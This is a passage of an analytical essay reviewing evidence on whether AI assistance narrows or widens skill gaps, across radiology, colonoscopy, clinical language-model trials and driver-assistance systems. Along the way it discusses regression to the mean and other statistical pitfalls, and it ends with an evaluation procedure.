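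The smaller number is more relevant to whether experts lose out, because experts differ from average radiologists in calibration as well as accuracy. It implies that a radiologist whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average still gains about 0.2 points. Under the larger number, an equally accurate radiologist with only average calibration would lose about 0.2 points. Both effects are small, and even the larger association was not significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match that of Yu and colleagues. The evidence leans towards more accurate radiologists gaining less, and the best might lose slightly.

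In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined radiologists' confidence case by case. They found that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists but did not improve their average performance. It helped when a radiologist was unsure and hurt when she was confident. An evaluator who only sorts people into experts and novices would miss this, because the same radiologist can be sure of one X-ray and unsure of the next.

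### Choosing a measure of skill

One advantage of job titles and years of experience is that they exist before the trial, so luck on the test can't affect who counts as an expert. Education also predates the trial, so regression to the mean cannot explain the levelling in the Argentine email experiment. Cruces and colleagues found that this levelling was nearly as strong in writing (0.382 standard deviations) as in content (0.389).

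Job titles and years of experience often put people in the wrong skill group. Suppose an assistant lowers true experts' scores by five points and raises true novices' scores by ten, and there are equal numbers of each. If job titles classify only 60% of each group correctly, the "senior" group gains (0.6 × −5) + (0.4 × 10) = 1 point on average and the "junior" group gains four. The trial then appears to show levelling, and the averages hide the harm to experts.

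Mistaking seniority for skill is common in radiology. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, junior residents detected 56.9% of cancers unaided, senior residents 55.4% and consultants 68.5%. Senior residents gained the most from AI, 8.7 percentage points against 4.7 for juniors. Using rank to measure skill would make this look like amplification between those two groups, but the seniors were no better than the juniors without AI. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction*, six radiologists looked for signs that a transplanted organ was working poorly, and their seniority also had no significant relation to their unaided accuracy.

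Pooling such studies is also difficult because there is no agreed definition of a senior reader. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on finding lung nodules, reports sensitivity gains of 17.4 points for juniors and 11 for seniors but warns against comparing them, because the studies defined the groups differently and only one gave a figure for seniors. That study counted a reader with five years' experience as senior. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* would put the same reader in its medium group, since its high-experience group starts at ten years. Many of the studies in this second review had only one reader in a group, so a difference between groups could be just a difference between two people.

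A separate pre-test is the best choice when an evaluator can run one, because it measures unaided performance directly. Its errors mostly obscure real patterns rather than create false ones, since noise in the scores puts some experts and novices in the wrong group, as job titles also do. The pre-test needs enough cases to be reliable, and those cases have to resemble the ones in the trial. Participants also have to take it seriously, because an expert who rushes through an unpaid pre-test will look like a novice.

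Familiarity with the task is a useful measure of skill when a person's skill varies from task to task. A programmer may know one part of a codebase thoroughly and have never opened another, and a single pre-test would average the two. An evaluator can ask about familiarity before each task and compare the effect of assistance on the same person's familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But people can be familiar with a task and still do it badly, and their own ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Familiarity with AI tools is a separate measure, and it did not predict benefit among the radiologists.

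### Ceilings and scales

Experts' limited room for improvement can also affect comparisons between experienced people. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with a model's help, while one with 15 years, who did better than the first when both worked unaided, did not. The researchers suggest a ceiling effect. Easy cases can hide harm as well as gains, because the assistant rarely errs on them and so rarely misleads anyone. A useful test includes cases that experts sometimes get wrong on their own, and others that they get right but the assistant gets wrong.

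Even without a ceiling, who gained more can depend on the scale. Suppose a novice improves from 50% to 70% and an expert from 90% to 97%. The novice gained 20 percentage points and the expert only seven. In odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer, the novice went from 1 to 2.3 and the expert from 9 to about 32. That multiplies the novice's odds by 2.3 and the expert's by 3.6. The same results are levelling in percentage points and amplification in odds, and neither description is wrong. If each error does equal harm, percentage points are useful because they show how many errors the assistant prevented. Odds are more useful for comparing improvements at different distances from the ceiling.

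Harm to an individual is easier to establish than levelling or amplification, because the result depends less on the scale. An expert who falls from 95% to 90% is worse off in percentage points, in odds and in errors per hundred cases. The change in a group's average, however, can still be positive on one scale and negative on another. If one expert rises from 80% to 84% and another falls from 99% to 96%, their average accuracy rises by half a point, but their average log-odds fall, because that scale gives more weight to changes near 100%.

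The choice of statistic also affects how much AI appears to narrow skill differences. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. Its statistical model estimates ability without AI and ability with AI separately, allowing for the difficulty of each question. The variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI, but the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the ability scores, was about 35% smaller. Riedl and Weidmann note that a ceiling for the best users explains part of the narrowing.

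They also found no user whom AI credibly made worse. But they could easily have missed a few experts who got worse, because many participants had answered only three questions alone. With so little data on each person, the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group's, and the group gained 16 to 24 percentage points.

### Three ways to compare work with and without assistance

An evaluator can have each person work both with and without the assistant, give it to some people and not others, or decide at random for each task whether the person may use it.

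Testing each person with and without AI requires fewer participants because differences between people drop out of the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues chose this approach because radiologists are expensive and vary a lot in skill. When each person goes through both conditions in turn, medical researchers call it a crossover trial, a term unrelated to a crossover between novices and experts. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a guide to pain trials, recommends the design partly because regression to the mean should affect both conditions about equally. That holds if the evaluator sorts people by an earlier test. If she sorts them by the unaided scores from the trial itself, only those scores include the luck that affected the sorting, and the false crossover returns.

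Giving the assistant to a random half of the people keeps the two conditions separate, but it takes many more participants, especially for comparing effects between skill groups. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) combined this random assignment with a separate measure of skill. In the study, 732 people judged whether the subjects of 160 photographs, shown in eight blocks of 20, were over 21. Everyone worked unaided in half the blocks, which measured their skill. In the other half, one group saw an AI's estimates and a control group did not. People whose skill scores were inflated by luck lose that advantage equally in both groups, so the difference between the groups at each level of skill is the effect of the AI.

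Randomising by task suits long pieces of real work, such as fixing software bugs, that nobody would do twice. The evaluator lists the tasks and records how familiar the person is with each one before randomly assigning each task to be done with or without the assistant. Someone who already knew the assignments might save the awkward tasks for the assistant. A weakness of this design is that one task can affect the next. If a programmer learns a technique from the assistant on Monday and uses it without the assistant on Tuesday, her unaided result improves and the assistance effect looks smaller. No form of randomisation works for people who refuse to work without AI.

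If the same people work first without AI and then with it, the effects of practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the AI, and the effects of tiredness for harm. Practice probably helps novices more, since they have more to learn, so it can make the AI seem to narrow the gap between novices and experts. In Riedl and Weidmann's main data, the chatbot always came second. They checked for order effects with 3,056 further answers and a model that estimated learning and fatigue separately, and concluded that, if anything, the order had made the benefit look slightly too small. Caplin and colleagues placed the AI blocks second, third, fifth and eighth, so that neither condition came entirely early or late.

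Memory is a separate problem when people see the same case twice. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between readings of a case and checked whether that was long enough. Radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. They also found no effect of order on diagnostic quality, though people got faster as they learned the software, which matters in any trial that measures time. A gap alone doesn't remove order effects. The pathologists in the cell-sample study waited two weeks between readings, but all of them used the AI second, so an effect of order could be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

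### A procedure for evaluators

1. Before collecting data, write down the outcome, the scale and the measure of skill. Choose a scale that reflects what errors cost in practice.

2. Test everyone unaided on cases that will not appear in the trial, including some that experts get wrong. To estimate reliability, correlate people's scores on the odd-numbered cases with their scores on the even-numbered ones. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the whole test is about 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.43 gives 0.6. If that is too low to separate experts from novices, add cases.

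3. In the trial, assign the assistant at random within each level of skill. If people work both ways, vary the order and mix aided and unaided work within sessions. Keep some people or cases unaided throughout.

4. Plot the assistance effect against the pre-test score instead of cutting the group in half. *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* warns that splitting people at the median does not control properly for regression to the mean, and that showing only gains hides unequal starting points. Report scores with and without the assistant.

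5. Run the analysis once on unaided work alone, treating half of it as if it were assisted. Any crossover in this dummy run is false. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends the same kind of check for health programmes, using periods when no programme was running.

6. For an earlier trial with no pre-test, use split sampling if the case-by-case data are available. If only averages are, multiply the experts' distance from the mean by 1 − reliability and compare the result with their reported loss. Experts who scored 20 points above average on a test with a reliability of 0.6 should appear to lose eight points by chance alone, so a reported loss of five would suggest that the assistant helped them.

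## Trials of clinical decision support

The best-known evidence for a crossover among professionals is the reanalysis of the 50-reader British mammography trial. Regression to the mean could explain much of that result.

### A mammography trial with no average effect

In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) ran the trial to test ImageChecker, a prompting program. The readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers trained in reading mammograms, and five breast clinicians. Each reader judged all 180 cases with and without prompts, in an individually randomised order. Sixty of the patients had cancer, which screening had caught in 40 and missed in 20.

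According to Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output*, the health service wanted to know whether radiographers, who are less qualified than radiologists, could replace a radiologist as the second reader of each mammogram if they had the program's prompts.

The prompts did not significantly change sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers recalled, or specificity, the share of healthy patients they did not recall. Sensitivity was about 78% with and without prompts. Taylor and colleagues also found no evidence that the prompts affected able and less able readers differently. The radiographers' average fell slightly with prompts, from about 76% to 74%, while the radiologists' hardly changed. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from a crossover.

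In a second study, the researchers chose 120 films to favour the program. They included only cancers that a reader had previously missed, 44 in all, and gave preference to those the program had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

### The reanalysis that found a crossover

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) suspected that gains and losses in the first study had cancelled out. To test this in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, they needed measures of each reader's skill and each cancer's difficulty.

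They measured skill by what they call discriminating ability, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls patients at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. Someone who finds 80% of cancers and clears 85% of healthy patients scores 0.65. Without prompts, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, averaging 0.57. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without prompts. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because every reader found them.

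Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two equations, one to the readings with prompts and one to those without. Each equation estimates the chance that a reader of ability s recalls a cancer of difficulty d. The equations could include squares and cubes of s and d, and also products of the two, which allow the effect of difficulty to depend on the reader's ability. A stepwise procedure added a term only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. The estimated effect of the prompts is the difference between the two equations:

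Impact(d, s) = P(recall with prompts) − P(recall without prompts)

On a plot of these estimates, the prompts seemed to harm the most able readers and help many of the others. Povyakalo and colleagues used the plot to choose cutoffs of 0.65 for ability and 0.5 for difficulty, then went back to the raw data. Among the 44 readers below the ability cutoff, sensitivity to the 45 easier cancers rose by 0.016 with prompts (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). Among the six above it, sensitivity to the 15 harder cancers fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). On average, the 44 readers each found less than one more of the easier cancers with prompts, and the six each found about two fewer of the harder ones.

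### Whether the six best readers really got worse

The confidence intervals overstate how certain this result is, since they don't account for how Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers into two groups. The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.65 after seeing the data, because readers above it seemed to do worse with prompts.

The loss also amounts to only about 13 fewer recalls across six readers. Without prompts, they recalled the harder cancers in 36 of 89 readings (40%), and a fall of 14.5 points leaves about 23 (26%).

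Regression to the mean could have produced most of those 13 lost detections. The researchers picked the six readers partly for their unaided readings of these same cancers, and then used those readings as the baseline. The other 44 readers recalled 29% of the harder cancers unaided. If the six were no better than the others at finding hard cancers and had been lucky the first time, they would have dropped to about 29% on a second reading even if the program had no effect. That drop would explain ten of the 13, leaving three that the prompts could have caused.

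A reader could easily get into the top group through luck on hard cancers. With 60 cancers and 120 healthy patients, finding one more cancer raises the ability score twice as much as avoiding one false alarm. Since nearly everyone found the easy cancers, much of the chance variation in sensitivity came from the hard ones.

Povyakalo and colleagues considered regression to the mean and discounted it, because discriminating ability had no statistically significant correlation with unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). If the six did not stand out for finding cancers, luck in finding them can't explain why they were in the group. This argument has some merit, since the six had a sensitivity of 79% across all 60 cancers, against 75% for the others, so most of their advantage came from raising fewer false alarms.

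But with only 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that two things are unrelated, especially when one is part of the other's definition. The argument also relies on sensitivity to all the cancers, while the claimed loss was on the 15 hardest, where the six did stand out, by 11 points. The reason Povyakalo and colleagues give therefore does not rule out regression to the mean.

Another problem is that the equations of Povyakalo and colleagues put the largest loss among cancers that the program had marked correctly. If bad advice harmed the best readers, they should have lost most on cancers that the program failed to mark. Neither group of cancers showed a significant effect when analysed separately. For a reader with an ability of 0.758, the estimated chance of recall for correctly marked cancers fell from 71% to 28%, and it is hard to see how a correct prompt could cause that.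 Luck is a more likely explanation, because the estimate is for the very top of the ability range, where there was only one reader.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the small gain among the other 44 readers in the reanalysis, because they were nearly the whole sample and so had close to average luck. Selecting the hardest cancers should also have made a loss slightly harder to find, since cancers that unusually many readers missed once would tend to be missed by slightly fewer the next time.

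The linked studies by Alberdi and colleagues are better evidence that the program could mislead professionals. Readers with the program recalled fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than a separate group did without it. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first. But 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so the group with the program was probably no less able. The comparison does not show whether the program harmed the best readers more than the others.

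Anyone with the original data could test the crossover by split sampling. A quicker check would be to pick the top six readers by their scores with prompts instead of without. If luck caused the original result, these six would appear to do worse without prompts. For now, the mammography crossover is a plausible hypothesis, but regression to the mean could largely explain the result.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

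Researchers can study bad advice more directly by deciding in advance when the advice will be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the suggestions, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

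| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Bad advice misled all three groups of radiologists, but it misled the most experienced group least. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the trade publication Inside Precision Medicine.

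Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these figures with readings made without AI, so the figures don't show how much the advice changed each group's accuracy. It could still have lowered experts' accuracy more than novices'. Suppose that, without advice, the very experienced radiologists would have rated 80% of the 12 misleading cases correctly and the inexperienced ones 50%. The bad advice would then have lowered the experts' accuracy by 34.5 percentage points and the novices' by about 30, even though the experts followed it less often.

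In an earlier experiment on diagnosing skin lesions, by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), the least experienced clinicians gained most from good AI support. When the AI was faulty, it misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

Newer experiments include the unaided readings that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as clear when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. The false alarms harmed novices and left experts unaffected, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings.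 The three groups did about equally well on these scans unaided, so experience predicted performance only when readers saw the AI's marks.

An expert can examine and dismiss a false alarm, but when the AI misses something, there is no mark to prompt a second look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues in which ten readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these images less. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers were not just accepting whatever the AI marked.

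Regression to the mean can't explain that fall in sensitivity, because the AI's errors, not the readers' earlier scores, determined which cancers were in the comparison. However, all the readers used the AI second, and the reported results are not split by skill. If the same fall happens in practice, it could produce the kind of crossover that Povyakalo and colleagues reported.

Test sets like these contain far more AI errors than doctors meet in practice, so they can measure how readers respond to an error but not how much harm the AI does overall. In the MASAI trial of Swedish breast screening, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per thousand women and cut the reading workload by 44%. But the trial compared groups of women, not readers of different skill, so the best readers could have done worse with AI despite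 the large overall gain.

### Trials that compare junior and senior doctors

*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies in which doctors looked for fractures with and without AI. With AI, junior doctors' sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 28) and senior doctors' by 10 (−2 to 23). Senior doctors' specificity also rose slightly, so their higher sensitivity did not come just from raising more false alarms.

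This looks like levelling, but less clearly than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They call the difference between juniors and seniors significant, yet the two confidence intervals overlap widely. A simple test that treats the two estimates as independent gives a p-value of about 0.13. The seniors' interval also includes a small loss. Anyone with a specialist qualification or more than five years of practice counted as senior, so the group probably included many doctors of average skill. Several of the studies also used equal numbers of broken and unbroken bones, which does not reflect ordinary hospital practice.

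Another 2026 meta-analysis, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues), found neither levelling nor a crossover. It pooled 13 studies of a type of breast scan that produces a series of thin slices. AI assistance brought no significant improvement for junior radiologists, senior radiologists or all radiologists together. The advice formula predicts something like this, because the AI alone was about as accurate as the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.89 and the radiologists 0.88.

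Lyu and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference between juniors and seniors, though, because only two of the 13 studies included juniors and only four included seniors. Where several radiologists had read overlapping sets of cases, the reviewers kept only the best result, which discarded much of the variation in skill that an evaluator would want to examine.

Individual studies differ on whether novices or experts benefit more. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014), seven breast specialists and 13 trainees read 100 mammograms with and without prompts. Sensitivity rose by about three percentage points in both groups. Specificity rose from 71% to 73% among specialists and fell from 73% to 70% among trainees. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the specificity results lean towards amplification,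 where assistance helps experts more than novices. Both groups read faster with the prompts.

In *Performance of Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Ultrasonography for Detection of Breast Lesions* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), one novice and one experienced radiologist classified breast lumps as benign or malignant from ultrasound images, with and without software. The results for the 148 lumps larger than two centimetres were closer to a crossover. The novice got 119 right alone and 120 with the software, while the experienced radiologist got 132 right alone and 125 with it. On smaller lumps, both did better with the software on an overall measure of accuracy.

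This study provides little evidence about how experts respond to advice, because a fixed rule raised a radiologist's rating by a level if the software called a lump possibly malignant and lowered it if the software called the lump benign. The experienced radiologist could not refuse a change she thought was wrong. It is also debatable whether she did worse with the software. Without it, she missed 12 of the 79 large cancers and raised four false alarms. With it, she missed none and raised 23 false alarms. Many doctors would accept 19 extra false alarms to find 12 more cancers, so fewer right answers do not always mean harm to patients.

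### Doctors working with language models

Most of these tools mark images or sort them into categories. Language models can also suggest diagnoses and explain them, so doctors have an argument to assess as well as an answer. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of this kind of help.

In the first, by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

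The doctors would have gained about 16 points if they had adopted GPT-4's answers, but they gained about an eighth of that. Their reliance, as measured by the advice formula, was very low, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when doctors follow a language model closely. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. The trial also used GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

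In the second trial, 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI could choose whether to consult a model on six cases. One group saw suggestions with deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases, while the other group saw the suggestions unaltered. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately, so the training did not fully protect them. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped at all, because it had no untrained group.

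This trial also had no group working without the model, so it compares good advice with bad advice and does not measure an assistance effect. Sánchez reports no results by skill for either trial, and the 94 participants across both were too few to detect anything but a large difference between strong and weak diagnosticians. It is therefore still unknown whether language models produce a crossover among doctors.

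Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. How doctors respond to wrong suggestions from colleagues might therefore help evaluators predict which of them a new tool will mislead.

### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible polyps on the live video. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of an endoscopist's performance, is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

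In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced endoscopists did worse without AI after they had started using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the researchers compared examinations done without AI by 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

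This was not a randomised trial, and other things could have changed over those six months. For example, if endoscopists began to keep the AI for patients they thought likely to have polyps, the patients examined without it would have had fewer polyps to find. The review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* counters that the patients and procedures in the later period should have favoured a higher detection rate. Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may just have looked less carefully once they were used to having help, rather than lost any skill. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, describes the finding as a possible change in behaviour and advises caution.

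A Norwegian trial has since tested both the immediate effect of AI and the effect of removing it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

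| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The middle column resembles a crossover, but only the inexperienced group's change was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients and procedures, AI multiplied that group's odds of finding a polyp by 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). The experienced group's odds ratio was 0.92 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a moderate loss, no effect or a small gain.

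The results for individual endoscopists do not suggest a general loss among the experienced either. All seven inexperienced endoscopists found polyps more often with AI, while three of the six experienced ones improved and three declined. The two experienced endoscopists with the highest starting rates declined and the two with the lowest improved, as regression to the mean would predict. The inexperienced group also had the higher detection rate before AI. The two groups saw different patients, so this does not prove that the inexperienced group was more skilled, but it is a reason not to assume that the experienced group was.

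Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill after they removed the AI. For the experienced group in this Norwegian study, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian interval rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but the intervals overlap, so both studies could be consistent with a smaller loss. The studies also used different measures. AI helps most with small polyps, and the Norwegian measure excludes those under five millimetres, so it would not show a decline in finding the smallest ones.

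### Crossover, levelling or neither

Medical trials show levelling more often than crossover, most clearly for fractures and for colonoscopy when doctors are grouped by experience. Many trials show no clear difference between skill groups. No trial has established a crossover, and few could have, because most sort doctors by seniority and include only a handful of the very best. Wrong advice clearly harms some experts, and when an AI misses something, even careful readers may miss it too. A crossover is therefore most likely where the AI is less accurate than the best doctors and its errors are omissions. Evaluators should test for it there, using a separate measure of skill and enough top performers to detect a loss of a few points.

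## Studies of driver aids and shared control of robots

The evidence so far contains a few hints that shared control harms skilled users, but no firm case. Shared control seems a likely place to find such harm because drivers and robot operators often cannot ignore a machine that shares the controls.

### Emergency aids and continuous aids

Some driver aids act only in emergencies. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash looks likely and the driver has not reacted, and electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Other aids act continuously. Lane centring steers the car towards the middle of its lane, and haptic steering guidance applies a force to the steering wheel that the driver can feel and resist.

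In the blending equation, an emergency aid has a weight of zero until something goes wrong. A skilled driver who brakes in good time never triggers it, so it doesn't interfere with her good decisions. It usually acts when a driver is braking late or not at all, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to improve on that. It could still harm a skilled driver by braking when there is no danger, but a decent system should rarely do this. A continuous aid has some weight on every bend, so if she steers better than it does, it can make her driving slightly worse all the time.

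Stability control is even less likely to cause harm, because no driver can brake one wheel at a time with a single pedal. In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, de Winter and Dodou distinguish machines that extend what a person can do from machines that take over part of a task she could do herself. An expert can outperform only the second kind, because the first kind does things she can't.

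The blending equation fits haptic guidance only loosely. In the systems that de Winter and Dodou discuss, the steering wheel controls the car in the usual way, so a driver who holds the wheel against the guidance still gets the steering angle she wants. Resisting takes effort, and her steering gets worse only to the extent that she yields to the guidance.

### Insurance claims by driver age

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a US organisation that analyses insurance claims, compared cars with and without crash-avoidance technology for drivers of different ages. The table shows the change in property damage liability claims, which cover damage that at-fault drivers do to other people's property. The Kia figures come from HLDI's *Impact of Kia Drive Wise collision avoidance features on insurance losses* (2021), the Honda figures from HLDI's *Impact of Honda Accord collision avoidance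 features on claim frequency* (2021), and the Subaru figures from Claims Journal's *Advanced Safety Equipment Slashes Young Driver Claim Rates More Than Half*.

| Car and technology | Under 25 | 25 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia Sportage, automatic braking and many other aids | −57% | −41% | −31% |
| Subaru, automatic braking and other aids | −21% | −18.5% | −6% |
| Honda Accord, collision and lane warnings only | −16.5% | −11.5% | −3% |

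Claims fell in every age group and fell most among the youngest drivers, which is levelling if age stands in for skill. The 3% fall among the oldest Honda drivers was not statistically significant.

But age is a poor measure of skill here, especially for the oldest group. In HLDI's model of collision claims, which cover damage to the insured car, Kia drivers aged 25 to 64 made 19.3% fewer claims than the youngest group, and those aged 65 and over made 17.6% fewer. The two older groups were about equally safe by this measure, so greater skill is unlikely to explain why the oldest drivers benefited least.

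Comparing drivers under 25 with those aged 25 to 64 comes closer to comparing novices with experts. A simple test on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the difference between these groups in the Kia data and 0.07 in the Honda data. Neither is convincing alone, but the difference is in the same direction for all three makes. Skill might still not be the reason. HLDI notes that young drivers have more frontal crashes, the kind this technology is best at preventing.

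The result closest to harm is a non-significant 1.8% rise in collision claims among Honda drivers aged 65 and over (95% confidence interval −1.0% to 4.7%). Claims Journal reports a similarly small, non-significant rise for Subaru. Among the same Honda drivers, claims for injuries to other people fell by a statistically significant 12.8%, so the technology probably did not make these drivers more dangerous overall.

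The cars also differed in more than their safety technology. The equipped Kia had a turbocharged engine and, according to Claims Journal, cost about $9,000 more than the cheapest version. *Insurance data show bigger benefits for young drivers from crash avoidance tech*, an announcement by HLDI's sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, nevertheless describes the comparison cars as identical apart from the technology. Such differences can create a false pattern by age. Honda's blind-spot camera seemed to help the oldest drivers most, but a further check by HLDI suggested that other differences between the cars might be responsible.

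HLDI also does not know who was driving or whether the aids were on. It classifies each car by its "rated driver", the person the insurer considers the greatest risk, so a parent may have been driving in some of the youngest group's crashes. Surveys suggest that most drivers leave these systems on.

Counting claims also leaves out their cost. Among Kia drivers aged 25 to 64, collision claims became 12% less frequent but 16% more expensive, and the total paid out hardly changed. The package may have prevented mostly minor crashes, or the better-equipped car may cost more to repair.

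An insurer could measure skill more directly by grouping drivers according to the claims they made before they bought the car, then comparing cars with and without the aid in each group. Regression to the mean should affect both kinds of car about equally.

### Newer crash data

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) draws on far more data. PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool records, and its dataset covers 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes in 16 states.

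To estimate the effect of automatic braking, PARTS compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. Automatic braking should change only the first number, while the second roughly indicates how much people drive. If cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 50 times, the estimated reduction is 50%. PARTS estimated a reduction of 49.1%. Automatic braking was less effective for older drivers, as in the insurance data, but age made no clear difference when PARTS counted only crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

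Continuous aids had much smaller effects. Cars with lane-departure warnings and lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back, ran off the road 5.3% less often than cars with neither. For cars that also had lane centring, the reduction was 4.4%. In a separate review of insurance and crash records, IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The institute's president compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

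Average effects this small could easily hide harm to some drivers. PARTS tested whether the effects of the lane systems varied with driver age and found no significant differences. However, it had no measure of driver skill and did not know which drivers had switched the systems on.

### Speeding with steering guidance

*Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, 2016) reports a simulator experiment in which 24 people drove a 1.8-metre-wide car along a 2.2-metre-wide lane marked with cones. They drove the 13.9-kilometre course without guidance and with each of three kinds of guidance, in varying order. The continuous version predicted the car's position and direction 0.7 seconds ahead and turned the wheel more strongly when the predicted error was larger.

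Drivers with continuous guidance stayed in the lane better and reported less workload, but they also drove 7 km/h faster on average. Many earlier experiments could not have detected the increase in speed because they held the car's speed constant. Mars and colleagues let speed vary and found no significant difference between a group with guidance and a group without. Melman suggests that their study may have missed an effect because people's preferred speeds vary so much.

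Melman's experiment also tested guidance that acted more like an emergency aid. It switched on when the car's predicted position was at least 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, and switched off once the error fell below 10 centimetres. Drivers kept to the lane better than without guidance and did not drive significantly faster, but they also did not report less workload. The convenience of continuous guidance may be part of what encourages people to speed.

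All of Melman's drivers had held a licence for at least five years. The experiment shows that experienced drivers can lose some of the aid's safety benefit by driving faster, but without a novice group it cannot show whether they do so more than novices. A long-held licence is also only a rough proxy for skill, as one participant had not driven in the previous year.

### When guidance is wrong or stops

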